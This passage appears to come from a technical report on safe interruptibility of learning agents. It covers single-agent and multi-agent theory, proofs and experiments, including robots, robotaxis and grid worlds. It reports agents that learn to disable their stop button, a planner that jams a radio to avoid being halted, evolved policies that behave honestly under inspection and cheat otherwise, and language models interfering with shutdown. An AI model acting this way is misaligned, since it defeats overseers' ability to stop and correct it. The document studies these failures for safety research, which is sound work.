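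A restriction can make a fix less urgent. Waymo's freeway ban stayed fully in force for the first nine days of its construction-zone update in June 2026, according to NHTSA. During that time, cars with the old software could not enter freeway construction zones, so a slower rollout lost the company some business but did not expose road workers to the defect. In the urgent example above, a restriction that prevented 99% of the dangerous events would reduce them from 2 to 0.02 per day of waiting, which would make about a week of staging worthwhile.

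## How interruptions change what a single agent learns

When staff stop a unit that learns while it works, the stop becomes part of the experience it learns from. Depending on its learning rule, the unit may ignore the stops, plan around them, or disable the stop button.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A delivery robot's state, for example, is where it is and what it carries. Its actions are the moves it can make, and after each one it receives a reward, a number engineers chose to express how well the task is going. A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action, or the probabilities of several actions, in every state. The value of an action is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

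The robot doesn't know these values at first, so it has to try actions that currently look worse, in case one of them turns out to be the best. Engineers call this exploration.

Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After every step, the agent corrects one entry. Q-learning uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

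and Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and a′ is an action it could take there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The square brackets contain the difference between the estimate based on the latest step and the old estimate.

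The rules differ only in which next action they use. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in s′ (this is what "max" means), whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next.

### A short route and a long one

Suppose the robot can take a long route around a yard, for a reward of 7, or go to the gate. At the gate it can cross, for a reward of 10, or stop, for a reward of 0. Either action ends the trip. Staff force it to stop on half of its visits to the gate. The trips are short, so the discount factor γ can be 1.

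Both methods learn that crossing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, but they learn different values for going to the gate. Sarsa averages over what happens there and gets 5, so the robot takes the long route. Q-learning uses the value of the best action at the gate and gets 10, so the robot keeps heading for the yard.

Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to a single stop. With a learning rate of 0.1, correct values at the gate and an initial estimate of 0 for going there, one undisturbed trip raises both estimates to 1. If staff stop the robot on its next trip, Sarsa's estimate drops to 0.9, while Q-learning's rises to 1.9. If staff stop the robot with probability p, Sarsa's estimate for the gate is 10(1 − p), and the robot switches to the long route when p exceeds 0.3.

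Q-learning does not always produce the behavior the operator wants. Its robot collects an average of 5 per trip when it could collect 7. If staff stop the robot because the yard is dangerous, they want it to learn to go around, but Q-learning will not teach it that, so engineers would have to lower the reward for crossing. But if staff stop it because of a week of repairs, Sarsa teaches it a detour that it may keep taking after the repairs end, because it will rarely go back to the gate to find out.

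The example also assumes that the robot records "stop" as its action when staff force it to stop. If it recorded "cross" with a reward of 0, Q-learning would also value crossing at 5.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong of Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, uses a warehouse robot to show how interruptions can change what an agent learns. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its environment, going outside earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors.

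Their solution is to make each interruption look like the agent's own choice. The interruption function I(s) gives the probability that an interruption should begin in state s. The interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the actions while it lasts, for example by stopping all movement. A third quantity, θ, scales the probability that the interruption takes effect. If the agent's own policy is π, it takes action a in state s with probability

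θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

Conrad and colleagues adopt this formula for drones and add a rule for handing control back.

θ is the chance that the stop button works once somebody has pressed it, not the chance that somebody presses it. Orseau and Armstrong need θ to be below 1 during learning, because an agent that always stopped at the gate would never cross the yard and could not learn what crossing is worth. They let θ rise towards 1 over time.

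A policy is safely interruptible if, for any interruption function and any interruption policy, some such schedule for θ lets the agent learn to act optimally for a world without interruptions. The test at a given moment compares the reward the agent would collect if all interruptions ceased from then on with the reward of the best possible policy from the same point. The strong version of the definition requires the difference to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes the goal as an agent that acts as though it will never experience another interruption. Such an agent gains nothing by preventing or provoking one.

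*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses interruptibility in a broader sense, which requires that people can always stop an agent.

Q-learning meets the strong version without modification. Ordinary Sarsa fails even the weak version, but a small change, called Safe-Sarsa, makes it meet the strong one. When someone interrupts the agent, Safe-Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the interruption imposed. At the yard gate, Safe-Sarsa would usually use "cross" in the update even on trips when staff had forced the robot to stop, and its estimate would approach 10.

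### What the proofs require

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rewards within fixed limits. They also assume that the learning rate shrinks, but slowly enough that the agent can still correct early mistakes. Despite the interruptions, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, even as its own random exploration fades away.

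Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that achieve this. In the first, an agent that has visited a state n times explores there with probability c/√n and sets θ to 1 − c′/√n. The second replaces √n with log t, where t is the total number of time steps. The constants c and c′ can each be any number greater than 0 and at most 1. The table shows how often the agent would ignore the stop button if c′ were 1.

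| Visits to the state, or total time steps | Ignored, visit schedule | Ignored, time schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 7% |

No operator would accept an emergency stop that fails one time in ten. A smaller c′ lowers these rates in proportion, but the agent takes longer to learn about the actions that staff usually prevent. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. Engineers would have to confine the ignored stops to a simulator or to situations where ignoring a stop does no harm.

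The reachability condition is also hard to meet on real hardware. A robot that drives off a loading dock cannot return to its earlier states, and people install stop buttons to prevent this kind of accident. The proofs also assume that the world stays the same, which is false when other agents are learning in it too.

Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an ideal agent that no computer could run. The agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic worlds, follows the best plan for the first one that fits its experience, and sometimes explores with a burst of random actions. With suitable schedules, it meets the weak version of the definition. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must resist shutdown. It refutes the general claim, but only for an agent whose designers have kept interruptions out of its model of the world.

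### An agent that disables the button

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) simulated an agent that could reach its own stop button. The agent moved around a grid, earning 10 points for each time step in a goal cell and losing 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed the button, after which remote control moved the agent away from the goal. The agent could prevent this by disabling the button first. It trained with Q-learning for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

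| Condition | Points per trial | Agent disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions begin after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the virtual world described below | 9,967 | No |

When the interruptions began during training, the agent learned to walk to the button and disable it before going to the goal. It lost 22 points by taking this detour, while the agent that left the button alone lost more than 4,000 points to interruptions.

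This does not necessarily contradict the proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because the conditions differ. The proof requires the agent to record the imposed actions as its own and to follow a schedule for θ. In the grid world, the agent apparently treated remote control as part of its environment, like the rain in the warehouse example.

Riedl and Harrison find several simple remedies insufficient. Hiding the button from the agent's sensors doesn't help, because it can still discover that locking a certain door leads to longer trials. Switching off learning during an interruption may still leave the agent with less reward for the whole trial. Compensating the agent requires giving it the right amount of reward in the right states, and too little still leaves it with an incentive to disable the button.

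Deleting interrupted runs from the training data can also mislead the agent. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which, leaving discounting aside, one action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3. The second action has a good and a bad outcome, and the agent gets interrupted only after the bad one. With those runs deleted, only the good outcome remains in the data, and the action seems to be worth 2/3. The agent then prefers it and gets interrupted more often. Deletion would have worked at the yard gate, because staff stopped the robot regardless of how the crossing would have gone, but people tend to press a stop button when things are going badly.

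As a remedy, Riedl and Harrison propose simulating an uninterrupted world. When someone presses the button, the agent begins receiving sensor data from a virtual copy of its surroundings and sending commands to a virtual body. It continues to earn simulated reward while a person steers the real machine. Afterwards, a non-learning copy of the agent takes the machine back to a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received. The learning agent returns from the simulation only after the machine reaches that state.

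This agent never disabled the button, but its 9,967 points include simulated ones. The real machine spent 263 steps of the trial under remote control or on its way back. The gradual return was also necessary. Without it, the agent left the button alone in the original layout, but disabled it every time when the researchers moved the button one cell and removed the penalty for being away from the goal.

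A street full of people is much harder to simulate exactly than a grid world. The agent may learn to avoid interruption if the task is harder in the simulation, or to seek interruption if the task is easier there. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that their method always works, and they say it gives no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own circuits or code.

### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

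Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem by adding one function to the usual description of a learning task. The function gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. It can represent a stop button, a safety filter, a worn motor or a supervisor who examines the whole policy before letting it run. The agent may therefore act differently from the policy it chose.

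An agent can respond to interruptions by steering towards situations where they are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch or avoiding supervised places. It can also alter its policy so that it doesn't trigger them, for example by behaving well only during an inspection.

The researchers compared four algorithms in two small grid worlds designed by Leike and colleagues. In the first, a supervisor may hold the agent in place unless the agent disables an off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, but many of its later actions are random.

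| Algorithm | How it judges what comes next | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (much like Safe-Sarsa) | By an action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (the ordinary kind) | By the action it carries out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward of whole policies | Yes | No |

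No algorithm behaved well in both environments. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore interference with their actions, so they don't disable the off switch, but they also fail to learn that whisky impairs them. The other two account for all interference, including the supervisor's. The results mostly match the theory, though Virtual Sarsa began to disable the switch more often near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate, whereas the proofs require one that shrinks.

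Virtual Sarsa is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it follows, yet interruptions don't change what it learns, just as they don't for Q-learning. Leike and colleagues had suspected that only off-policy methods, which can learn the value of a different policy, would be unaffected. An engineer therefore has to check which next action the update uses.

A third experiment tested an agent that could exploit a flaw in its reward. Before letting it do a real task, a supervisor ran its policy in simulation and forced it to abort if it cheated there. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to cheat in both settings, and the supervisor caught them. Empirical Sarsa chose to work only in the simulation, where cheating went unpunished. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved honestly in simulation and cheated on the real task. All 100 training runs gave these results.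 Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable even though they earn less, because they make the flawed reward obvious to the supervisor.

Designers can sometimes make a Q-learning agent account for some kinds of interference and ignore others. The agent ignores interference if it records the action it carried out, and accounts for it as part of the environment if it records the action it intended. A delivery robot could record its intended action when a wheel slips, so that it learns to turn more carefully, and the imposed action when staff stop it. This works only if the interference depends on the robot's choice in its current state, which excludes interference by a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

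### Learning in a limited time

A guarantee about the limit of infinite experience doesn't show how an agent behaves after a month. Richard Möhn tested Q-learning and Sarsa on a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, and interrupted them whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. With interruptions, the cart's average position shifted from 0.07 to 0.16 units left of centre under Q-learning, and from 0.06 to 0.12 under Sarsa. Möhn drew no firm conclusion, because the figures took a long time to settle and he could not explain some of the patterns. His interruptions also ended the run instead of imposing another policy, so the proof did not cover them.

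Ending the run when an agent is stopped can itself teach the agent to avoid stops. Standard learning programs assume that no reward follows the final state, so they treat a stop as losing everything the agent could have earned afterwards. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with a neural network and gave it no reward or penalty for being stopped. It still learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings fell sharply. Their remedy is to treat a stopped run as cut short rather than finished, so that the update includes the estimated value of the next state.

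Their main aim was to help robots learn from a supervisor's stops, and their results are a warning to operators who want the same. When a supervisor stopped the lander only for descending too fast near the ground, a method that learned just to avoid stops kept the lander in the air. A stop rules out one behaviour but doesn't show the agent what to do instead. Combining the stops with what the lander had learned earlier worked much better. When stops were based on how far each action fell short of the best one, this combination raised the success rate from 62% to 99%. The supervisors in these experiments were also simulated, so the figures are weak evidence about stops by people who are tired or distracted.

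Methods that adjust the policy directly have another weakness. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows mathematically that an agent trained this way receives no learning signal in states where an override always takes control. Its policy can therefore remain unreliable in the situations where supervisors intervene most.

### Obedience and planning

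Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns, not whether it obeys. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the override itself stops the agent, and the agent's values only determine whether it has a reason to work against the override. A robot with no such reason may still accidentally crush the stop button under a pallet, because it has no reason to protect the button either.

Not resisting shutdown is a weak requirement in other ways too. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that receives negative rewards until it shuts down and zero reward afterwards. The paper's definition counts this agent as not resisting shutdown, even though it would switch itself off as soon as it could. The definition also allows an agent to resist for a while as long as it shuts down later. Carey and Everitt's stricter definition, shutdown instructability,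 rules out such delays.

The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that plans with an accurate model of being stopped. Suppose the delivery robot can jam the staff's radio before it goes to the gate, but loses 1 point of reward for doing so. This planner assigns a value of 5 to the gate, 7 to the long route, and 9 to jamming the radio and then crossing, so it jams the radio. Q-learning with properly recorded stops assigns 10 to the gate and 9 to jamming first, so it leaves the radio alone.

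Orseau and Armstrong prove that a policy that is optimal given the interruptions is not, in general, safely interruptible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that if an agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward, no choice of that reward can make it meet all of five common conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. The concern also has some empirical support, since Schlatter and colleagues saw some tool-using AI models interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026).

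One reply is to give the planner a false model in which the stop button does nothing. It would then value the gate at 10 and have no reason to jam the radio, but it would also not prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong note that a robot that people switch off every night at 2 am should arrange its work so that the stop does little harm, and they suspect that preparing for stops needs a completely different solution. The same applies to a unit that has to restart for a software update.

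*Core Safety Values* proposes several separate rewards in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. They score each agent against the best result possible in a run of the same length, so it can still learn to work well in the time it has. They tested the method on agents collecting coins in a grid world and call it promising. It addresses the incentive to stay on longer, but an agent might have other reasons to interfere with a stop.

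An operator can avoid much of the problem by training units without interruptions and then switching off learning before they enter service. In Riedl and Harrison's experiment, the agent that first experienced interruptions after training never disabled the button, although it lost over 40% of its points to them. However, such a unit cannot adapt until its next release. If engineers train that release on the fleet's logs, the training data will include the interruptions, so the logs need to distinguish the actions each unit chose from those an operator imposed.

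## Interruptions among many agents that learn separately

Halting one unit also affects others, which wait behind it or find a way around. If those units learn from experience, they learn from the halt too, and may even learn to prevent halts without ever having been interrupted themselves. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) studied this problem mathematically in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, starting from an example with two self-driving cars.

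### Two cars on a narrow road

Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars keep learning as they drive. They earn reward for making fast progress and lose some for getting too close to the vehicle in front, so without interference they learn to drive fast and keep a large gap. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes for safety, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob never takes over.

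Suppose Bob's car earns 10 points a minute at full speed and 4 while Adam's car is braking, and loses 1 point a minute for following too closely. Adam brakes half the time when he has room, and never when Bob's car is too close. Keeping a safe gap then earns an average of 7 points a minute and following closely earns 9, so Bob's car learns to follow closely. If Adam never braked, the safe gap would be better, at 10 points to 9.

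Adam's controls still work, but he no longer dares to use them. When snow makes the road slippery and he needs to slow down, Bob's car is too close behind him. The designers gave passengers a brake for situations the software could not handle, but Bob's car has learned a habit that makes Adam's brake useless.

Methods that protect a single learner don't help here. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa keep an agent from learning to avoid its own interruptions, but nobody interrupts Bob's car. The car records its own actions correctly, and a safe gap earns less reward as long as Adam keeps braking. The learning rule in Bob's car treats Adam's braking like any other feature of the road.

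A malicious passenger could use the same effect on purpose. Adam could train Bob's car to drive dangerously by braking only when it keeps its distance. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look for learning methods that withstand any pattern of interruptions.

### A standard that does not need a best policy

For one learner, safe interruptibility means that the agent still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. With several learners, there may be no such policy. The best way for Bob's car to drive depends on how Adam's car drives, and Adam's car is still learning too. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the environment seems to each learner to keep changing because the other agents' policies change. The agents might settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its policy alone, but in general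 this can't be guaranteed even for simple games.

El Mhamdi and colleagues instead propose a definition called dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns each step of learning rather than the final result. Its two conditions must hold for any interruption function and any interruption policy.

- **Exploration.** Some schedule lets θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, rise towards 1 while the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
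- **Independence.** Given the current state, the action and all the agents' current estimates, θ has no influence on how an agent's estimates change in the next step.

In symbols, the independence condition is

P(Q′ᵢ | Q₁, …, Qₘ, s, a, θ) = P(Q′ᵢ | Q₁, …, Qₘ, s, a).

Here Q₁ to Qₘ are the current tables of the m agents, Q′ᵢ is agent i's table after the step, s is the state, and a is the action whose value the agent is estimating. If the condition holds, interrupted agents can settle only on estimates that would also be possible without interruptions.

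The definition doesn't require the agents to learn anything useful, since a table that never changed would meet the independence condition. The paper appeared at NIPS, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, and one reviewer asked whether the new definition implies the old one, or the reverse (NIPS, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Neither seems to imply the other. The unchanging table meets the new definition but not the old one, because it never finds the best policy. An agent whose estimates depend slightly on θ can still meet the old definition if that influence fades with time, but it breaks the independence condition at every step until then.

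A learning rule can meet the independence condition only if θ does not affect it, either directly or through the data. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule neutral if its formula does not use θ and the data for the update do not depend on θ once the state, the estimates and everyone's actions are fixed. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not, because its updates use the next action even when an interruption imposed it. A single agent with a neutral rule and enough exploration meets both conditions, so the problem in the two-car example must come from having a second learner.

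### Agents that observe every action

A joint action learner keeps a separate estimate for each combination of the agents' actions. If Bob's car learned this way, its table for driving at full speed might look like this, with a large penalty for a crash.

| | Adam's car drives on | Adam's car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's car keeps its distance | 10 | 4 |
| Bob's car follows closely | 9 | −100 |

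Every entry is correct regardless of why Adam's car brakes. If Adam brakes more often, Bob's car updates the right-hand column more often, but the values in it stay the same. This is the idea behind Theorem 2, which states that joint action learners with a neutral rule meet the definition as long as they explore enough. In the proof, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and all the agents' actions, so an interruption can affect them only by changing those actions.

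Bob's car still has to choose its action before it knows what Adam's car will do. If it goes by the best entry in the table, 10, it keeps its distance. If it assumes the worst (minimax), it compares 4 with −100 and also keeps its distance. But if it predicts Adam's behaviour from experience, it will expect him to brake half the time when he has room and never when he hasn't. The averages are then again 7 for keeping its distance and 9 for following closely, so it follows closely even though every number in the table is right.

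The theorem covers the estimates but not the predictions. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and would extend the independence condition to everything that an agent's choice depends on. In the published version, they recommend minimax because the other agents' actual behaviour does not affect it. But minimax could make a fleet very timid, since a robotaxi that always expected the worst from every car nearby would hardly move. If the agents look for the best entry instead and several are equally good, they need some way to agree on one.

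The size of the table is a bigger obstacle. If each unit has five possible actions, two units have 25 combinations in each state and ten have almost 10 million, so a fleet of 3,000 could not learn this way. Each agent would also have to observe exactly what every other agent did at every step.

### Agents that observe only their own actions

An independent learner has a much smaller table, with estimates only for its own actions. It learns as if it were alone, treating the others' actions as chance. Engineers often choose this method because it needs less computation, and it frequently works in practice, though this isn't guaranteed. According to Theorem 3, however, independent Q-learners do not meet the definition, even with a neutral rule and enough exploration.

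The proof uses a game with a single state. At every step, agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if they choose the same number. An interruption forces a to choose 0 and b to choose 1. Someone presses both stop buttons at every step, and each interruption takes effect with probability θ.

Suppose that b's estimates currently favour 1, and a chooses 0. Agent a earns a point only if b chooses 0 as well. For this to happen, b has to escape the interruption, which has probability 1 − θ. It also has to explore, with probability ε, and then pick 0 from the two options at random. The probability that a earns the point is therefore

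ε(1 − θ)/2.

With ε at 0.1, this probability falls from 0.05 to 0.005 as θ rises from 0 to 0.9. Agent a's estimate for choosing 0 depends on this probability, and therefore on how often interruptions take effect, so the independence condition fails.

In that case a should choose 1 with or without interruptions, so the distorted estimate does no harm. The result is more worrying if we extend the calculation to the case where b favours 0. The table shows the average reward that a would get for each choice.

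| b's estimates favour | a's choice | Reward when θ = 0 | Reward when θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.905 |

When θ is 0.9, agent a learns to choose 1 whatever b would prefer, because interruptions make b choose 1 most of the time. Likewise, b learns to choose 0. If the interruptions then stop, a chooses 1 and b chooses 0, and they earn a point in only 9.5% of steps until they learn something new. If they had agreed on a number, they would earn a point in 90.5% of steps, missing only when one of them explores.

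According to an earlier result by Claus and Boutilier, independent learners in games this simple end up playing an equilibrium if they are not interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude from Theorem 3 that even this weak guarantee fails when people can interrupt the agents.

### Discarding the interrupted steps

The remedy is to tell every agent at the end of each step, before it updates its table, whether an interruption took effect anywhere in the system. If one did, all the agents discard that step. According to Theorem 4, independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration then meet both conditions.

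In the coordination game with θ at 0.9, both agents are uninterrupted in only 1% of steps. In those steps, b follows its own policy, so if it favours 1, it chooses 0 with probability 0.05, as it would without interruptions. Agent a therefore learns the right value, but 100 times more slowly.

On the narrow road, Bob's car would discard every step in which Adam brakes. It would keep the steps just afterwards, when both cars are still slow. These do no harm because Bob's car learns from them only what to expect when it is already slow. The discarded steps were the only evidence that keeping a safe gap leads to driving slowly. Without them, keeping the gap is again worth 10 points and following closely is worth 9.

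A reviewer questioned one step in the proof of the lemma behind this theorem. In the preprint, that step takes the probability that no interruption happens and the agents take certain actions, and splits it into two factors. The rules of probability allow the order used in this split, so the lemma appears to hold.

Its assumptions are harder to meet in a fleet. Each agent must observe the state of the whole system, including the position and speed of every other agent, though it need not know their actions. The signal must also cover every interruption. An operator's backend knows about the halts it orders, but it may not know at once that a police officer has taken over a car, or that a car has stopped because it lost its connection. According to another comment in the NIPS reviews, cars from different companies might not exchange such signals at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues responded in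 the published version that safe interruptibility may not be achievable for agents that don't communicate, so the cars would need a common standard for reporting interruptions.

The paper contains no experiments, and its proofs cover only agents that store their estimates in tables, whereas most modern systems use neural networks.

### Deleting the wrong steps

Discarding data can also create a bias, as the single-learner example in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* showed. Whether it does depends on which steps engineers delete.

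Suppose warehouse robots cross a wet ramp, and in one crossing in ten the robot slides into a danger zone, where staff take over and steer it out. If engineers delete every crossing that led to a takeover, the record will contain no slides, and the robots will learn that the ramp is perfectly safe. Taking over in only some of the slides would not remove this bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* points out that it persists even when the interruption probability stays slightly below 1 and the agent keeps visiting every state.

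Theorem 4 requires a narrower deletion, covering only the steps in which someone imposed an action, beginning with the one after the slide. The slide itself stays in the record because it resulted from the robot's own action. The proof assumes that whether an interruption takes effect in a step is independent of how that step turns out, and labelling a step as interrupted because of where it ended breaks that assumption.

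Even with the correct deletion, the estimates for the danger zone stay at their starting values if staff take over every time a robot reaches it. If those values are zero, a place where a robot could fall off a ledge is rated no worse than an empty corridor. As with a single learner, some interruptions must therefore fail to take effect.

### How often agents must ignore a stop

Theorem 1 offers two schedules that are supposed to provide enough exploration. One of them contains a mistake. It sets the exploration probability of m agents that have been in a state n times to

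ε = c / n^(1/m),

and θ to 1 − c′ / n^(1/m), where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. In the other, log t replaces n^(1/m), where t is the total number of steps.

The proof has to cover the worst case, in which people try to interrupt all the agents at every step. The agents might then try an unusual combination of actions only when all m of them escape interruption and explore at the same moment. With the root schedule, the probability of this is proportional to

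εᵐ(1 − θ)ᵐ = (cc′)ᵐ / n².

The proof in the preprint has 1/n where the calculation gives 1/n². The difference matters because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. An event whose probabilities have a finite sum happens only a limited number of times, so the agents could stop trying some combinations, and the exploration condition would fail. The conference version still has the m-th root.

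A 2m-th root would fix the schedule, because the probability would be proportional to 1/n. For one agent, this is the square root that Orseau and Armstrong use. The logarithmic schedule is correct, since powers of log t grow too slowly to make the sum finite. Theorems 2 and 4 require only that some suitable schedule exists, so the mistake does not affect them.

Both valid schedules become impractical as the number of agents grows. The table shows how often an agent would ignore a stop command after a million visits to a state, or a million steps in total, if c′ were 1.

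| Agents | Stops ignored, 2m-th root | Stops ignored, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 50% | 7% |
| 100 | 93% | 7% |

With the root schedule, a fleet of 100 would hardly ever stop when told to. The logarithmic schedule keeps agents equally likely to obey an interruption at any fleet size, but exploration almost stops. At the millionth step, with c also set to 1, two agents both explore and both escape interruption about once in 36,000 attempts. For ten agents, this happens about once in 6 × 10²² attempts.

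El Mhamdi and colleagues say they chose such slow schedules for the worst case and that faster ones may work in practice. That is reasonable, since no operator tries to stop every unit at every step. But the proof doesn't guarantee enough exploration under a faster schedule, so the operator would have to check by experiment that the agents explore enough.

### The cost of discarding steps in a large fleet

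El Mhamdi and colleagues don't calculate how much experience a fleet would lose under Theorem 4, but a rough estimate follows from their rule. If people interrupt each unit in 1% of steps, independently of the others, a fleet of N units keeps a fraction 0.99^N of its experience.

| Units | Steps kept, separate interruptions | Steps kept, all units halted together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
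| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |

At one step per second, 1,000 units with separate interruptions would learn from about one second in every six and a half hours. To keep half of its steps, the fleet could allow each unit only about a minute of interruption per day. One wait for a field crew would use up weeks of a robotaxi's allowance.

Halting the whole fleet at once loses far less training data, because all the interruptions fall within the same 1% of steps. A fleet-wide halt that blocks a city's streets is therefore easier to remove from the data than routine stops of individual units, which hardly anyone notices but which can ruin the data. Real interruptions often cluster, for example during a storm, so the actual loss would lie between the two columns.

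One reviewer called the discarding rule "overly strong". An obvious way to relax it is to discard a step only if an interruption took effect nearby. A robot that checks only itself and its ten nearest neighbours for interruptions would keep about 90% of its steps in a fleet of any size.

Theorem 4 does not cover this shortcut, which can fail when the effects of a halt spread. In a line of cars, Adam's braking slows the car behind him, then each car after that. If the sixth car discards steps only when someone interrupts one of the two cars ahead of it, it will keep the steps in which Adam's braking slowed it down. A robot halted in a warehouse aisle can also send others on detours through distant aisles, and the queues may last long after the robot has moved on. A robot that observes only its surroundings would learn that those aisles are slow, with no sign that a halt was the cause.

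The shortcut should be safe if a unit's reward and next observation depend only on the units within the chosen distance, because the argument behind the lemma would work for that smaller group. Few fleets meet this requirement exactly, but an operator could test a distance in simulation by training the same units with and without halts and comparing their estimates. If the estimates differ, the distance is too short.

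### Bias in which states the agents visit

Dynamic safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns from a given step, but they can still affect which steps occur. If staff send every halted robot to the depot, the fleet will get a lot of experience of the depot and its exits and little of the far end of the warehouse. Each update still moves an estimate in the right direction, but estimates for rarely visited places stay inaccurate for longer.

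El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that interruptions can decide the outcome when several equilibria are possible. In the coordination game, agreeing on 0 and agreeing on 1 are equally good. Suppose that two joint action learners start with all their estimates at zero, and an interruption forces both of them to choose 0. They earn a point, so their estimate for that combination rises before they have tried agreeing on 1. They keep choosing 0 after the interruption ends. No update was wrong, but an interruption that forced both to choose 1 would have led them to agree on 1 instead.

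This does no harm if the equilibria are equally good. If agreeing on 1 earned 2 points, the agents would eventually find out through exploration, but in a large fleet this could take longer than the fleet is in service. People outside the fleet may also care which option the agents choose, even when the agents' reward is the same for both. For example, two delivery routes may take the same time, but one passes a school. If staff happen to halt robots more often on the quieter route, the fleet could settle on the one past the school, even with learning rules that meet the definition.

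### Later research

Nobody appears to have extended the four theorems to larger or more realistic groups of learners. A year later, several of the same researchers returned to interruptions in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), but with a single learner and an adversary who can falsify what it perceives. In their example, people can interrupt the agent in one state but not in another. If the adversary makes the second state look like the first, an agent that always takes the action it considers best will repeat the wrong action and stay trapped in the second state, where nobody can stop it. Occasional random actions let it escape, but they also keep it from always following the best policy. An attacker who falsified a traffic feed shared by a whole fleet might trap many units this way, a case the single-agent proofs don't cover.

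In October 2026, Conrad and colleagues compiled a table of six research areas related to interruptions. None of the areas covers several learners that people interrupt separately. The table focuses on what matters for drone navigation, so it is only weak evidence that such research doesn't exist.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that when software agents delegate work to each other, overseers should be able to stop single actions as well as whole computations. This requires a reliable record of every task an agent has started or delegated. The record could also help with learning by showing which agents a halt had affected and therefore which of their steps to discard.

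## Returning control to a unit after an interruption

An interruption ends with a handback, the return of control to the unit's own software. A safe stop does not guarantee a safe handback. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and then passed it, and in 2023 a Cruise car came to a halt and then dragged a pedestrian.

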